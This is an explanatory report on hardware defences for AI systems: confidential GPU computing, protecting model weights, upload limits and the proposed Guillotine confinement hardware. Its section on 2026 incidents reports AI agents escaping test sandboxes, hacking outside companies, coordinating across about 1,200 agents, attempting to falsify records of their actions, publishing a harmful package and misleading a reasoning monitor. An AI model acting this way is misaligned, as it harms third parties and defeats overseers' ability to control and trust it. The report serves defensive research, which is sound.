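1. The company's software starts in a protected virtual machine on the processor, which signs an attestation report about it.
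2. The virtual machine asks the GPU for a report of its own, which shows that the GPU is genuine and has its confidential mode on. The two also agree on a key for encrypting the data they exchange.
3. The company checks both reports and sends the virtual machine the key that unlocks the weights.
4. The virtual machine sends the weights to the GPU through the encrypted connection. The GPU decrypts them and stops the rest of the computer from reading its memory.
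5. Users' questions and the model's answers travel through the same encrypted connection.

The company needs both reports because each covers only one part of the machine. The processor's report is especially important because the virtual machine receives the key before the GPU receives the weights. If an attacker has forged that report, the "virtual machine" may be an ordinary program that the attacker can read. The attacker would then have the key even if the GPU's report is genuine. Chuang and colleagues exploited this weakness with forged TDX reports.

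Thiergart and colleagues write that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also rely on the processor's TEE to isolate their memory and check their code, so attacks on TDX or SEV-SNP can put the weights at risk there too. They want the GPU to refuse access by itself, whatever the processor does. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, works this way, so the customer doesn't have to trust the processor.

Even a correctly isolated GPU could leak weights through a "composition attack", which combines permitted operations to do something forbidden. For example, a program may need to copy data within the GPU's memory and to send answers to users. An attacker who controlled the order of these steps could copy weights into the memory that holds answers and then send them out. Thiergart and colleagues say current products have no mechanism to prevent such combinations. One remedy is to let the GPU run only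 a few large, fixed programs, after checking that no combination of them leaks data.

Large models run on many GPUs at once, so the connections between GPUs need encryption too. As of April 2025, confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support this, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025).

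It is still unclear how much confidential computing slows AI models. Gekker and colleagues say systematic measurements are needed across different chips, models and security settings. They also describe a large gap between demonstrations and systems in daily use, where operators need, for instance, to manage keys on many machines and investigate incidents without seeing inside the protected environment. Microsoft is working with OpenAI on these problems, and Amazon with Anthropic.

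### Changing a model's answers through another chip

A server contains several small computers besides its main processor and GPUs. The baseboard management controller (BMC) lets staff manage the server remotely, and many AI data centres also use a data processing unit (DPU) to handle networking, encryption and security. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium showed how an attacker could use one of these chips to change the responses users get from an AI model.

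Eclypsium's researchers remotely altered the weights of a model on an Nvidia system, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. In one example, the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user had no sign that anything was wrong. The Rowhammer attacks on GPUs mostly ruined a model's accuracy, whereas Eclypsium could choose which answers to change.

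The attack used direct memory access, which lets a device read and write the server's memory without going through the main processor. Network cards need this to move data quickly. An attacker who controls the DPU can use the same access to change a model's weights, or presumably to read them.

The Eclypsium researcher Stas Lyakhov reports a way past Secure Boot on Nvidia's BlueField-3 data processing unit (DPU), which he used to install malware that runs as the DPU starts and then attack the server's memory (Lyakhov, in *bootkit in front of a bootkit*). The attacker generally needed to be on a network that could reach the DPU or the baseboard management controller (BMC), and certain security settings had to be off. Getting that far may not be very difficult, since HD Moore disclosed several BMC vulnerabilities in the summer of 2026 that offer a way in.

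Nvidia replied that the industry already knew about everything in these scenarios and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says they depend on how operators configure them. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two outside experts CNN asked to review the work, found the results credible and called the attacks fundamentally the same as other direct-memory-access attacks. The demonstration is therefore better evidence of what a badly configured AI server allows than of a new flaw in Nvidia's chips. Eclypsium also has an interest in publicizing the problem, because it sells monitoring for GPUs, management controllers and other data-centre equipment (*ai data center security*).

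NVIDIA promotes its BlueField data processing unit (DPU) as a separate place to run security software, so that the software keeps working even if an attacker takes over the server. This separation helps against attacks that start on the server, including those by an AI agent running there, but it doesn't protect the server from a compromised DPU. Operators also depend more on the DPU's firmware as they move more security work to it.

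### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues propose moving the weights from the ordinary server to a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations. Users could send it a question and receive an answer, but the device would have no command for reading the weights.

Banks already protect encryption keys in a similar way, using hardware security modules. A bank's computer sends a document to the module and gets back a signature, while the key stays inside. The secure weight module would protect an AI model's weights the same way, but it would need roughly the computing power of a GPU, and existing modules contain much simpler chips.

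The main attraction is how little software the device would need. Gekker and colleagues say that even the most advanced TEE systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. Their module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. It would keep the weights in memory that the owner can write only once, and questions and answers in separate memory. Fixed circuits would connect the two, and a separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything except the permitted calculations. Engineers might also be able to prove important security properties of such a simple chip mathematically, which is probably impractical for an ordinary processor.

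Because the memory would be inside the enclosure, an attacker could no longer slip a cheap interposer into a memory slot. The enclosure would also have to resist someone who steals the module and takes it to a laboratory. It would need to detect drilling or probing, erase its secrets before the thief could read them, and avoid leaking them through its power use or electromagnetic signals. The usual standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that adequate protection would take 18 months to 4 years to develop.

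Secure enclosures are harder to design for AI chips because the chips produce so much heat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that this heat must escape without weakening the security boundary, and that adapting existing enclosures may take substantial work.

The answers are a harder problem because each one reveals something about the model, whereas a well-designed digital signature reveals nothing useful about the bank's key. An attacker can collect many answers and train another model to imitate them, a method called distillation. Distillation can reproduce much of what made the weights valuable without copying them.

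The module could limit the information in each answer. To choose each word, a model calculates a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The module could return only the few most likely ones, or just the final text, which would reveal much less to an imitator than the full list would. It could also add small random errors, withhold the model's reasoning and look for suspicious patterns in users' questions. Cryptographers spent decades establishing which operations a bank's module can safely offer, and Gekker and colleagues say nothing comparable exists for AI models. They consider distillation an unsolved problem for many uses.

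Speed and maintenance will also affect whether anyone buys the device. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%. Owners must be able to repair the module's firmware without giving thieves a way in, and someone has to control the keys that approve those repairs. The complete module is probably several years from production, and no public prototype appears to exist.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes a more radical approach, in which the manufacturer builds the weights permanently into the chip's transistors. There would be no separate file to copy, but the owner would need new chips for each new set of weights. This could be a serious disadvantage for companies that update their models every few months.

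In the workshop behind Gekker and colleagues' agenda, 14 experts rated possible projects by importance. Confidential computing ranked fourth and the secure weight module eighth. Neither reached the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also accounts for the effort required and the amount of existing work. Some of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, but the agenda's disclosure statement doesn't list secure weight modules among the recommendations that would directly help Irregular's business.

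### A guarantee processor in every AI chip

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would protect weights, but Petrie and colleagues designed it mainly for the much more ambitious purpose of letting governments check each other's AI development without revealing secrets. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned their report.

In a flexHEG device, each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt the data, sign statements about the AI chip's work, and block operations that its rules forbid. It could encrypt model weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only certain other flexHEG devices could decrypt them and a stolen file would be useless on an ordinary GPU.

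The same equipment could verify an agreement between countries. Suppose two governments agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and one of them trains a model on 10,000 chips. Each guarantee processor counts the calculations on its own chip and sends a signed total to the others. If the sum is 6 × 10²⁵, the processors can issue a signed statement that the model is below the limit. The other government doesn't learn the exact total or how the model works.

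If someone opened the enclosure, a tamper-detection system would erase all secrets, including the key that signs such statements. It could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues want this system to be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it over a network.

Updates would be compulsory. For example, a guarantee processor might have to install new firmware every three months or stop its AI chip from working. Owners could then no longer leave a flaw unpatched for years, which was one of the problems with the EDK II bug. But the update system would become an extremely valuable target for attackers, who might change the rules on every chip by signing a false update or stop the chips from working by delaying a real one.

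Governments could abuse the same power. A state that controlled the updates could disable chips in a rival country or stop its own citizens from running programs it disliked. Petrie and colleagues would let different groups set the rules, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. They also want the design to be open to inspection and list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible safeguards. A quorum would make it harder for one state to abuse the system, but it would do little to protect people whose governments all agree on a restriction.

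Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that controls in AI chips would be better than restricting access to open-weight models, but says that any such system must protect civil liberties, work on a very large scale and deal with older chips. The last condition is hard to meet because a GPU without a guarantee processor will not enforce any rules. Rule-breakers could look for such chips on the existing black market. Gomes cites a US case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia GPUs in about eight months.

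FlexHEG also conflicts with the main idea behind the secure weight module, which is that a device would be easier to verify if it did only one thing. FlexHEG has to run general-purpose firmware that can enforce rules nobody has written yet, and more flexible firmware gives programmers more opportunities to make mistakes. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically possible but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. In 2025 they were still calling for development to begin, and no public prototype appears to have followed.

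### A narrow way out

There is a simpler way to protect a large model, which is to make the connection out of the data centre too slow for stealing it. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and all outgoing data has to pass through one outlet that carries 1 megabit, or 10⁶ bits, per second. Copying the weights takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days.

This holds even if the attacker controls every computer behind the outlet, as long as the outlet enforces the limit in hardware. A more skilled attacker, human or AI, can't make the data leave any faster. The attacker could cut the time to 23 days by storing each weight with a quarter as many bits, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse. If the attacker has to hide the weights in 1% of the normal traffic to avoid notice, sending the full terabyte takes about 25 years.

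The outlet still has to be fast enough for customers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes placing a copy of a weaker model on each side of the outlet. Both copies predict each token (a word or part of a word) of the strong model's answer. If they predict it well, the data centre has to send only a small correction, which the copy outside can use to reconstruct the text. In an optimistic example, this compresses answers a hundredfold, to 0.1 bits per token. Ignoring other traffic, 1 megabit per second could then carry 10 million tokens per second, enough for 200,000 people at once if each receives 50 tokens per second. Without compression, it would be enough for 2,000.

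The post gives a 25% chance that the method could cheaply prevent theft by anyone who doesn't get past the data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful extra defence. These are personal estimates from before GPT-5, made by someone who is not a security expert. Much depends on how many words a company sells for each weight in its model. A small, popular model may send out many times its own size in data, which makes it harder to set a useful limit.

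The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes a limit of this kind. Computers with direct access to the weights would sit in a "weight enclave" inside a single building, and staff would have to carry larger amounts of data out on encrypted drives. This could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres, which the task force treats as an open question.

Limiting how fast data can leave also protects only large secrets. The ideas behind a model, such as a better training method, may fit in a short document or a conversation, and RAND warns in a separate report that such insights can leak through low-bandwidth channels. An intruder could also use the model inside the data centre without taking the weights, which Redwood Research considers less serious than theft but still dangerous.

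### How close today's hardware comes to level 5

RAND's levels describe a company's whole defence, including its buildings and staff, so a chip alone doesn't have a level. Still, the experts who have compared current AI hardware with level 5 agree that the hardware falls short. Gekker and colleagues say that confidential computing and TEEs offer some security but were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. Thiergart and colleagues find gaps in current AI chips. For example, Blackwell depends on the processor, and manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Their task force wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

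RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about what a company could build now. It describes level 5 buildings, made with proven technologies, in which components called data diodes let information travel in only one direction. The plan avoids some of the weaknesses of ordinary servers by accepting limited connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access, so it would be a poor fit for a public chatbot that changes every few weeks. RAND recommends such buildings for national security and emergency services, not for general use, and says the next steps are detailed design and prototypes.

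It would also be hard to confirm that a finished building had reached level 5. Companies normally test their defences by hiring experts to attack them, but Gekker and colleagues say no commercial service can fully imitate a highly resourced state. They suggest giving the testers advantages that a state might obtain, such as an employee's password, access to the building and full knowledge of the design.

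## The AI escapes of 2026 and hardware designed for confinement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed AI escapes in 2026, most of which happened during tests of how well their models could hack. In such a test, the model runs on a server and sends commands to a separate computing environment called a sandbox, which is supposed to have no route to the outside world. The model escapes if its commands reach other people's computers, even if its weights stay on the server.

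### Which boundaries failed

The largest escape began on 8 July at OpenAI, which was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. The agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with tools) found previously unknown flaws in that server's software and used them to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI blames flaws in supporting software, indirect network paths and unexpected cooperation among the agents.

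Agents had already taken control of the server in late June through a different flaw. OpenAI blocked that route on 5 and 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents had found another way through by the next day.

Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Many had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

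Anthropic then searched records of its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations during tests built by a partner company, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but the test machines were misconfigured and did have access. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident of the same kind, which had occurred in January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

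Irregular had also let one of Meta's models reach the internet by mistake, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's systems, according to Fortune (2026). Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors rather than a software flaw like the one at OpenAI. Google has confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran, according to Willison's blog (2026).

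In another case, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took unauthorized actions online. Because the testers had granted the access deliberately, this was not a failure of confinement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions this case alongside the company's own cases.

| Incident | Boundary that failed |
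|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July | Software flaws in the package server, and network rules that let sandboxes reach it |
| Anthropic's four incidents, disclosed in July and September | Configuration of the test environment |
| Meta's incident, disclosed in August | Configuration of the test environment |
| Google's incidents, May | Probably configuration, since the same partner ran the test |
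| UK test of Mythos 5, disclosed in August | None, because the testers allowed internet access |

None of these accounts blames a flaw in a chip.

### What better hardware would have changed

The defences described so far would not have prevented the configuration errors. When a model sends a message through an open connection, every memory access is valid, so memory tagging and CHERI would not block it. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Much simpler hardware could have isolated them, since a wrong setting can't connect a machine that has no physical route to the internet. The sandbox still needs some way to exchange commands and results with the model. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to allow only that connection by default and to check the setup before every test.

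Better hardware might have stopped a few steps of the OpenAI incident. One of the package server's flaws was that it accepted a forged credential. This is a logic error, so a memory check would not catch it. At Hugging Face, one agent used a memory-safety bug that exposed a small amount of data stored next to the block the program was reading. Memory tagging would probably have stopped that read, and CHERI should have. But the agents gained much more from flaws in how Hugging Face's servers processed data files, and the main flaws did not depend on an invalid memory access.

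A separate attack on OpenAI's own systems is a better argument for hardware. On 19 July, agents used a flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take full control of the host machine. A container is a sandbox that shares its host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can defeat it. Memory tagging or CHERI might have helped if this was a memory-safety bug. A timely patch would also have helped, because the flaw and a method of exploiting it were already public.

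OpenAI has since required high-risk model code to run inside virtual machines, each with its own kernel, so an agent that takes over the kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. OpenAI also put two separate layers of network controls around these machines. The incident shows why it needs both layers. On 9 July, two agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One then tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it until it found a way around them through the package server.

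Hypervisors have flaws too. Mythos Preview could not build a working exploit for the hypervisor bug that Carlini and colleagues reported in April, but a later model might. Anthropic has since moved its high-risk internal security tests to stronger isolation and is asking unreleased models to try to escape from its virtual machines so that it can fix the flaws they find. Anthropic found no model that had broken through the sandbox to reach something outside in the internal tests it reviewed, although models had exploited several configuration errors. So the weak points in 2026 were mostly around the virtual machine rather than in it. Once companies fix those, hypervisor flaws will matter more, and hardware designed for confinement could make a bigger difference.

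### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a short paper by computer scientists at Harvard and Princeton, is the most detailed proposal for such hardware. It assumes that the attacker is the AI model itself, which may be hostile and may study its surroundings to learn how to escape. The proposal combines special processors, a small hypervisor and physical switches with laws that would require companies to use them.

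They consider ordinary virtualization insufficient because a virtual machine and its hypervisor share caches and branch predictors, which can leak information, as in Spectre attacks. A model could use such leaks to learn how the hypervisor works and then look for a weakness.

Guillotine avoids most of this sharing with two kinds of processor core. Model cores run only the model's code, and hypervisor cores run only the hypervisor. Each kind has its own caches and main memory, and no wires lead from the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. The model cores can't contact a network card, a disk or even a graphics processor (GPU) directly. Suppose the model needs a record from a database:

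1. The model core writes the request into a small area of memory that it shares with the hypervisor, and sends a signal.
2. A hypervisor core reads the request and decides whether it is reasonable.
3. If it is, the hypervisor core contacts the database itself.
4. The hypervisor core puts the answer in the shared area and signals the model core to collect it.

The hypervisor can log each request. The hardware limits how often a model core can signal the hypervisor, so the model can't overwhelm it. A hypervisor core can also pause a model core, read or change anything in its memory, run it one instruction at a time, wipe its caches and predictors, or switch it off.

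The same separation should make Rowhammer much less useful for an escape, because the hypervisor's data is no longer in rows next to the model's. Timing leaks would be harder to remove completely, because the model could still time the hypervisor's responses, which might reveal something about how it handles requests.

Another feature stops the model from adding or altering machine code while it runs. Mickens and colleagues intend this to prevent runaway self-improvement. A model that can use a language such as Python could get around the restriction, because the processor treats a Python script as data. The restriction would also be inconvenient for legitimate programming, since an AI agent that writes software usually has to build and run it.

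The hypervisor can be much simpler than an ordinary one because it doesn't have to divide a processor among many customers or imitate hardware for any operating system they choose. Mickens and colleagues want developers to prove its code correct, as the seL4 team did for its kernel. If the hypervisor detects an internal error, it restarts the system in a mode that disconnects the model.

### Attestation and the off switch

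Guillotine uses attestation to ensure that a dangerous model runs only on suitable hardware. An administrator's console checks that the machine has genuine Guillotine chips and an approved hypervisor before loading the model. Regulators could request the same proof for a model already in use.

When the hypervisor connects to another computer over the network, it also presents a regulator-issued certificate that warns the other computer it may be dealing with a dangerous AI. Guillotine hypervisors refuse to connect to each other, so that their models can't work together to improve themselves.

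These checks depend on secret keys inside the chips. A company that wanted to avoid the expense of Guillotine might try to extract the keys, as Chuang and colleagues did with Intel's, and use them to forge the proof. Mickens and colleagues call for tamper-resistant hardware and regular in-person inspections, which would also include a search for added equipment. Mickens and colleagues worry that a model might persuade a technician to install it.

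Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model can exchange data with the outside world through the hypervisor |
| Probation | Administrators restrict those exchanges or record more of them |
| Severed | The model loses all outside contact but stays on, so that administrators can examine it |
| Offline | Switches cut the power and physically disconnect the cables |
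| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, and someone has to replace them before the model can run again |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware |

The hypervisor can tighten the isolation by itself, and so can three of the seven administrators. Only the administrators can loosen it, and at least five must agree. If the hypervisor and the administrators' console stop receiving regular signals from each other, the system goes offline.

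The voting rule is meant to protect against a model that manipulates its keepers. To loosen the isolation, the model would have to win over five of the seven. It would also need five to prevent the administrators from tightening it, because if it had only four, the other three could still act. Suppose a model had a 20% chance of persuading any one administrator, and the seven decided independently. The chance that at least five would give in is

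21 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8² + 7 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8 + 0.2⁷ ≈ 0.5%.

A single keeper would give in 20% of the time. But an argument that convinces one of seven colleagues may convince the rest, so the benefit is probably smaller than if they decided independently.

Guillotine is a proposal. Mickens and colleagues describe no prototype and give no measurements of speed or cost. Speed could be a serious problem, because GPUs do most of the computation when a model runs and a hypervisor core would have to handle every request to them.

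Some of the parts exist separately, including processors that can clear their caches and predictors, and small kernels with proofs of correctness. Nvidia's data processing units also provide a separation similar to Guillotine's between the model and its supervisor, although Eclypsium's attack came through one of these units. None of this shows how well a complete system would work or what it would cost.

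### Guillotine and the July agents

Hardware designed for confinement would have put a stronger barrier around the agents' own machines in the OpenAI incident, but the agents would still have had a way out if OpenAI had given them the same package server. They needed the server to install software, so the hypervisor would have had to allow some requests to it. A person or program would have had to distinguish harmful requests from normal ones.

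Mickens and colleagues give this job to a "misbehavior detector", which they treat as a black box. They sketch several ways to build one, such as filtering a model's answers or examining its internal calculations, but don't choose one because the best method depends on the model. The hardware gives the detector reliable information and carries out its decisions, but can't ensure they are correct.

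Guillotine's ban on connections between its hypervisors would not have kept the July agents apart either, because they communicated by leaving messages on a shared server. To stop this, OpenAI would have had to give each agent its own server, or use a shared one that hid each agent's activity from the others.

The hardware could have helped with record-keeping. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained small falsifications. OpenAI says it saw no attempt that affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. On a Guillotine machine, a separate core would record the model's activity, so investigators would have a copy that the model couldn't easily alter.

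Stronger off switches would probably have made little difference, because OpenAI was slow to notice the problem. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents a week later. The company then stopped the tests with ordinary software controls. It says its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, although it makes this claim in hindsight.

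An off switch also cannot undo what a model has already released. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. Cutting power to the model after that hour would not have removed the package from those systems.

### The argument over confining an AI

The idea of confining a powerful AI is much older than these incidents. Mickens and colleagues trace the concern to a 1966 paper by I. J. Good, who used the term "intelligence explosion" for what might follow once a machine surpassed human reasoning. Philosophers and AI researchers later debated whether people could keep such a machine in an "AI box", which would limit what it could learn and do. Sceptics worry mainly that the box may leak, that the AI may persuade someone to let it out, and that a box tight enough to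 hold the AI may make it useless.

Of these worries, hardware can do most about leaks. Separate cores and memory remove many of the side channels described earlier, and a slow output connection limits how much data can leave. But a box has to let some information through for anyone to benefit from the AI, and a model can hide a message in permitted traffic. The July agents used the package server this way, without relying on a chip's timing.

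The guard an AI has to persuade used to be a human but is now often another AI, because people can't read millions of transcripts. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the records of its incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but those that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this despite plenty of evidence that the internet was real. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with stronger hints that it was real, the model mostly carried on. A detector on a Guillotine machine could make the same mistake as the monitor, even if the hardware gave it a perfect record of the model's activity.

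Two possible answers to this are monitors that look only at actions and voting among administrators. Neither is certain to work, but together they would require a model to defeat several different checks at once. Anthropic admits that before July it relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment.

The worry about usefulness is the hardest to address with hardware. A model with no outside connections can still solve a mathematical problem it is given, which may be enough for a dangerous experimental model. But most customers want agents that search the web, read email, install software and change files on other machines. Even Guillotine's standard level lets the model do such things through the hypervisor, since few people would use it otherwise. The UK test of Mythos 5 is the clearest example, because the internet access was intentional and a perfect sandbox would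 still have allowed it.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, which Willison quotes, the cryptographer Matthew Green imagines replacing the package server with email, Slack or shared documents, and the test agents with people's personal AI assistants. Each assistant might run in its own sandbox but still read messages from the others. Green says this has "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs" (a worm is malware that spreads from one machine to the next). Better isolation of each assistant would not prevent a worm, because the harmful message would arrive through a channel that the owner wants to keep open.

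A chip can still restrict which computers an agent reaches and how much data it sends, but it can't distinguish a reasonable request in an email from an attempt to mislead, for the same reason it can't recognize a logic error in a login page. Making that distinction requires software, people or the model's training. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent further incidents as agents become more capable.

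Changing a model or its instructions can greatly reduce harmful behaviour. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both companies were testing their own models, and Anthropic warns that its simulation results may not carry over to the real internet. A 30% failure rate is far too high for an agent whose only restraint is its own behaviour, so companies will still need sandboxes, including for agents that must use the network.

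## How long hardware fixes take, and whether AI can shorten them

Guillotine is a design that has not been built, which is not unusual. The table compares how far each of the report's cases has progressed. A principled remedy is one that removes the cause of a flaw instead of blocking one known attack.

| Case | Flaw or need first public | First principled hardware remedy | First product | Machines covered now |
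|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety bugs, memory tagging | 1988 or earlier | 2019 (Arm's scheme) | 2023 (Pixel 8) | Unknown for phones; no x86 PCs or servers |
| Memory-safety bugs, CHERI | 1988 or earlier | About 2010 | 2026 (ICENI, small numbers) | Close to none |
| Speculative execution | 2018 | 2018 (time protection) | None complete | None fully |
| Rowhammer | 2014 | By 2025 (a counter for every row) | None known | Probably none |
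| EDK II boot flaw | September 2026 | Not needed; firmware fix in October 2026 | November 2026 (HPE's firmware) | Unknown |
| Stale data in server TEEs | By 2021 | Before 2021 (hash tree) | Early SGX, for PCs | No Intel or AMD servers |
| Theft of model weights | By 2024 | 2025 (flexHEG) | None; Nvidia's confidential GPUs protect less | None |
| AI escapes | 1966 as a worry, 2026 in practice | 2025 (Guillotine) | None | None |

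The date given for memory-safety bugs is the date of the Morris worm, which spread partly through a buffer overflow. Arteris treats the worm as the start of software security.

The last column is the weakest because there seems to be no public count of how many phones run with memory tagging switched on, or how many servers have the EDK II fix. Judging by the other columns, inventing a remedy is rarely the slowest step. Ge and colleagues described time protection the year Spectre became public, and almost nine years later no mainstream chip fully provides it. Intel had a remedy for stale data but then left it out of its servers.

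### Patches, new chips and old machines

An update to software, firmware or microcode is the fastest repair. Apple took 12 weeks to fix the bugs that Calif used, and AMD's new refresh mode reached some desktop boards about 13 months after Phoenix became public. But many flaws in a finished chip can't be fixed this way without side effects. Arteris warns that a microcode fix can slow the chip down or remove a function. *VSpector* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2026) states that makers can usually deal with a bug in a manufactured processor only by disabling the affected feature.

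A new chip takes much longer. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) say in *Design Conductor* that bringing a leading-edge design to market takes 18 to 36 months and well over $400 million, even with hundreds of engineers. Checking the design often accounts for more than half the spending, because sending a single design to the factory can cost tens of millions of dollars. They present these figures as common industry knowledge, without a source. They work for Verkor, a company that designs chips with AI, so they benefit if the usual process looks slow.

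Owners then have to replace their existing machines. Taneja and Qureshi expect today's vulnerable DDR5 modules to last more than another decade, and Intel plans security updates for SGX into the early 2030s, presumably because customers will still be using it. For some flaws, such as checkm8 in older iPhones, only replacing the device helps.

These delays add up. Suppose fixing a flaw requires a new chip that takes three years to reach the market, and that machines last ten years, with owners replacing a tenth of them each year. Half of the machines would have the new chip eight years after the flaw was discovered, and the last old machine would be replaced after 13 years.

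### Nine doublings

METR measures AI progress with a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is already at the limit of what its current tasks can reliably measure, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

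The growth rate depends on the period and the measure. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure, in which the model must succeed 80% of the time.

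At four months per doubling, a three-year design cycle spans 36 ÷ 4 = 9 doublings, and 2⁹ = 512. A model that can handle one-hour tasks when engineers start on a chip would be followed, by the time the chip goes on sale, by one that can handle 512-hour tasks, or about 13 working weeks. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Doubling time | Growth over 36 months | Over 18 months | Over 6 months |
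|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 5,000 times | 71 times | 4 times |
| 4 months | 512 times | 23 times | 2.8 times |
| 196 days | 48 times | 7 times | 1.9 times |

The top left figure is a hundred times the bottom left one, although both use METR's data. All of the three-year figures are extrapolations, because nobody has measured anything close to nine doublings beyond today's models.

The horizon measures how long a task can be before the model fails half the time, so the figure of 512, even if exact, would not mean 512 times as many attacks or 512 times as much damage. A longer horizon lets a model attempt attacks that used to need weeks of expert work, but attackers still need a motive, a target and access to the target's network. They already leave most known vulnerabilities unused, so a shortage of bugs evidently isn't what limits most of them. Defenders can also use the same models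 to find and fix the bugs first.

Some defences, such as CHERI's bounds check, don't weaken as AI models improve. A long design cycle is riskier for defences that rely on secrecy or on attacks being tedious, as target row refresh did, because designers have to guess how much tedious work an attacker will be able to do three years later.

### AI agents that design processors

If AI shortened the design cycle to six months, the value in the middle row of the table would fall from 512 to 2.8. Krishna and colleagues forecast that teams with systems like theirs will finish the most complex designs in three to six months.

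Their own demonstration was much simpler. In 12 hours, Verkor's AI agent, Design Conductor, turned a 219-word description of a small processor into several versions of a complete layout, the file a factory needs to make a chip. The processor ran at 1.48 GHz in simulation, short of the 1.6 GHz target, and the company compares its speed to that of a 2011 Intel Celeron. Verkor's processor handles instructions strictly in order, so it lacks most of the features that make modern processors fast and prone to leaking data.

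Krishna and colleagues report that the agent sometimes misread hardware code as a list of steps, when it describes circuits that all work at once. It once concluded that fewer lines of code would make the circuit faster. When the description lacked a precise speed requirement, the agent sometimes produced a significantly worse processor. The researchers still consider experienced human architects essential. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), too, agents wrote and tested the processor, but a human set the goals, approved the work and decided when to stop.

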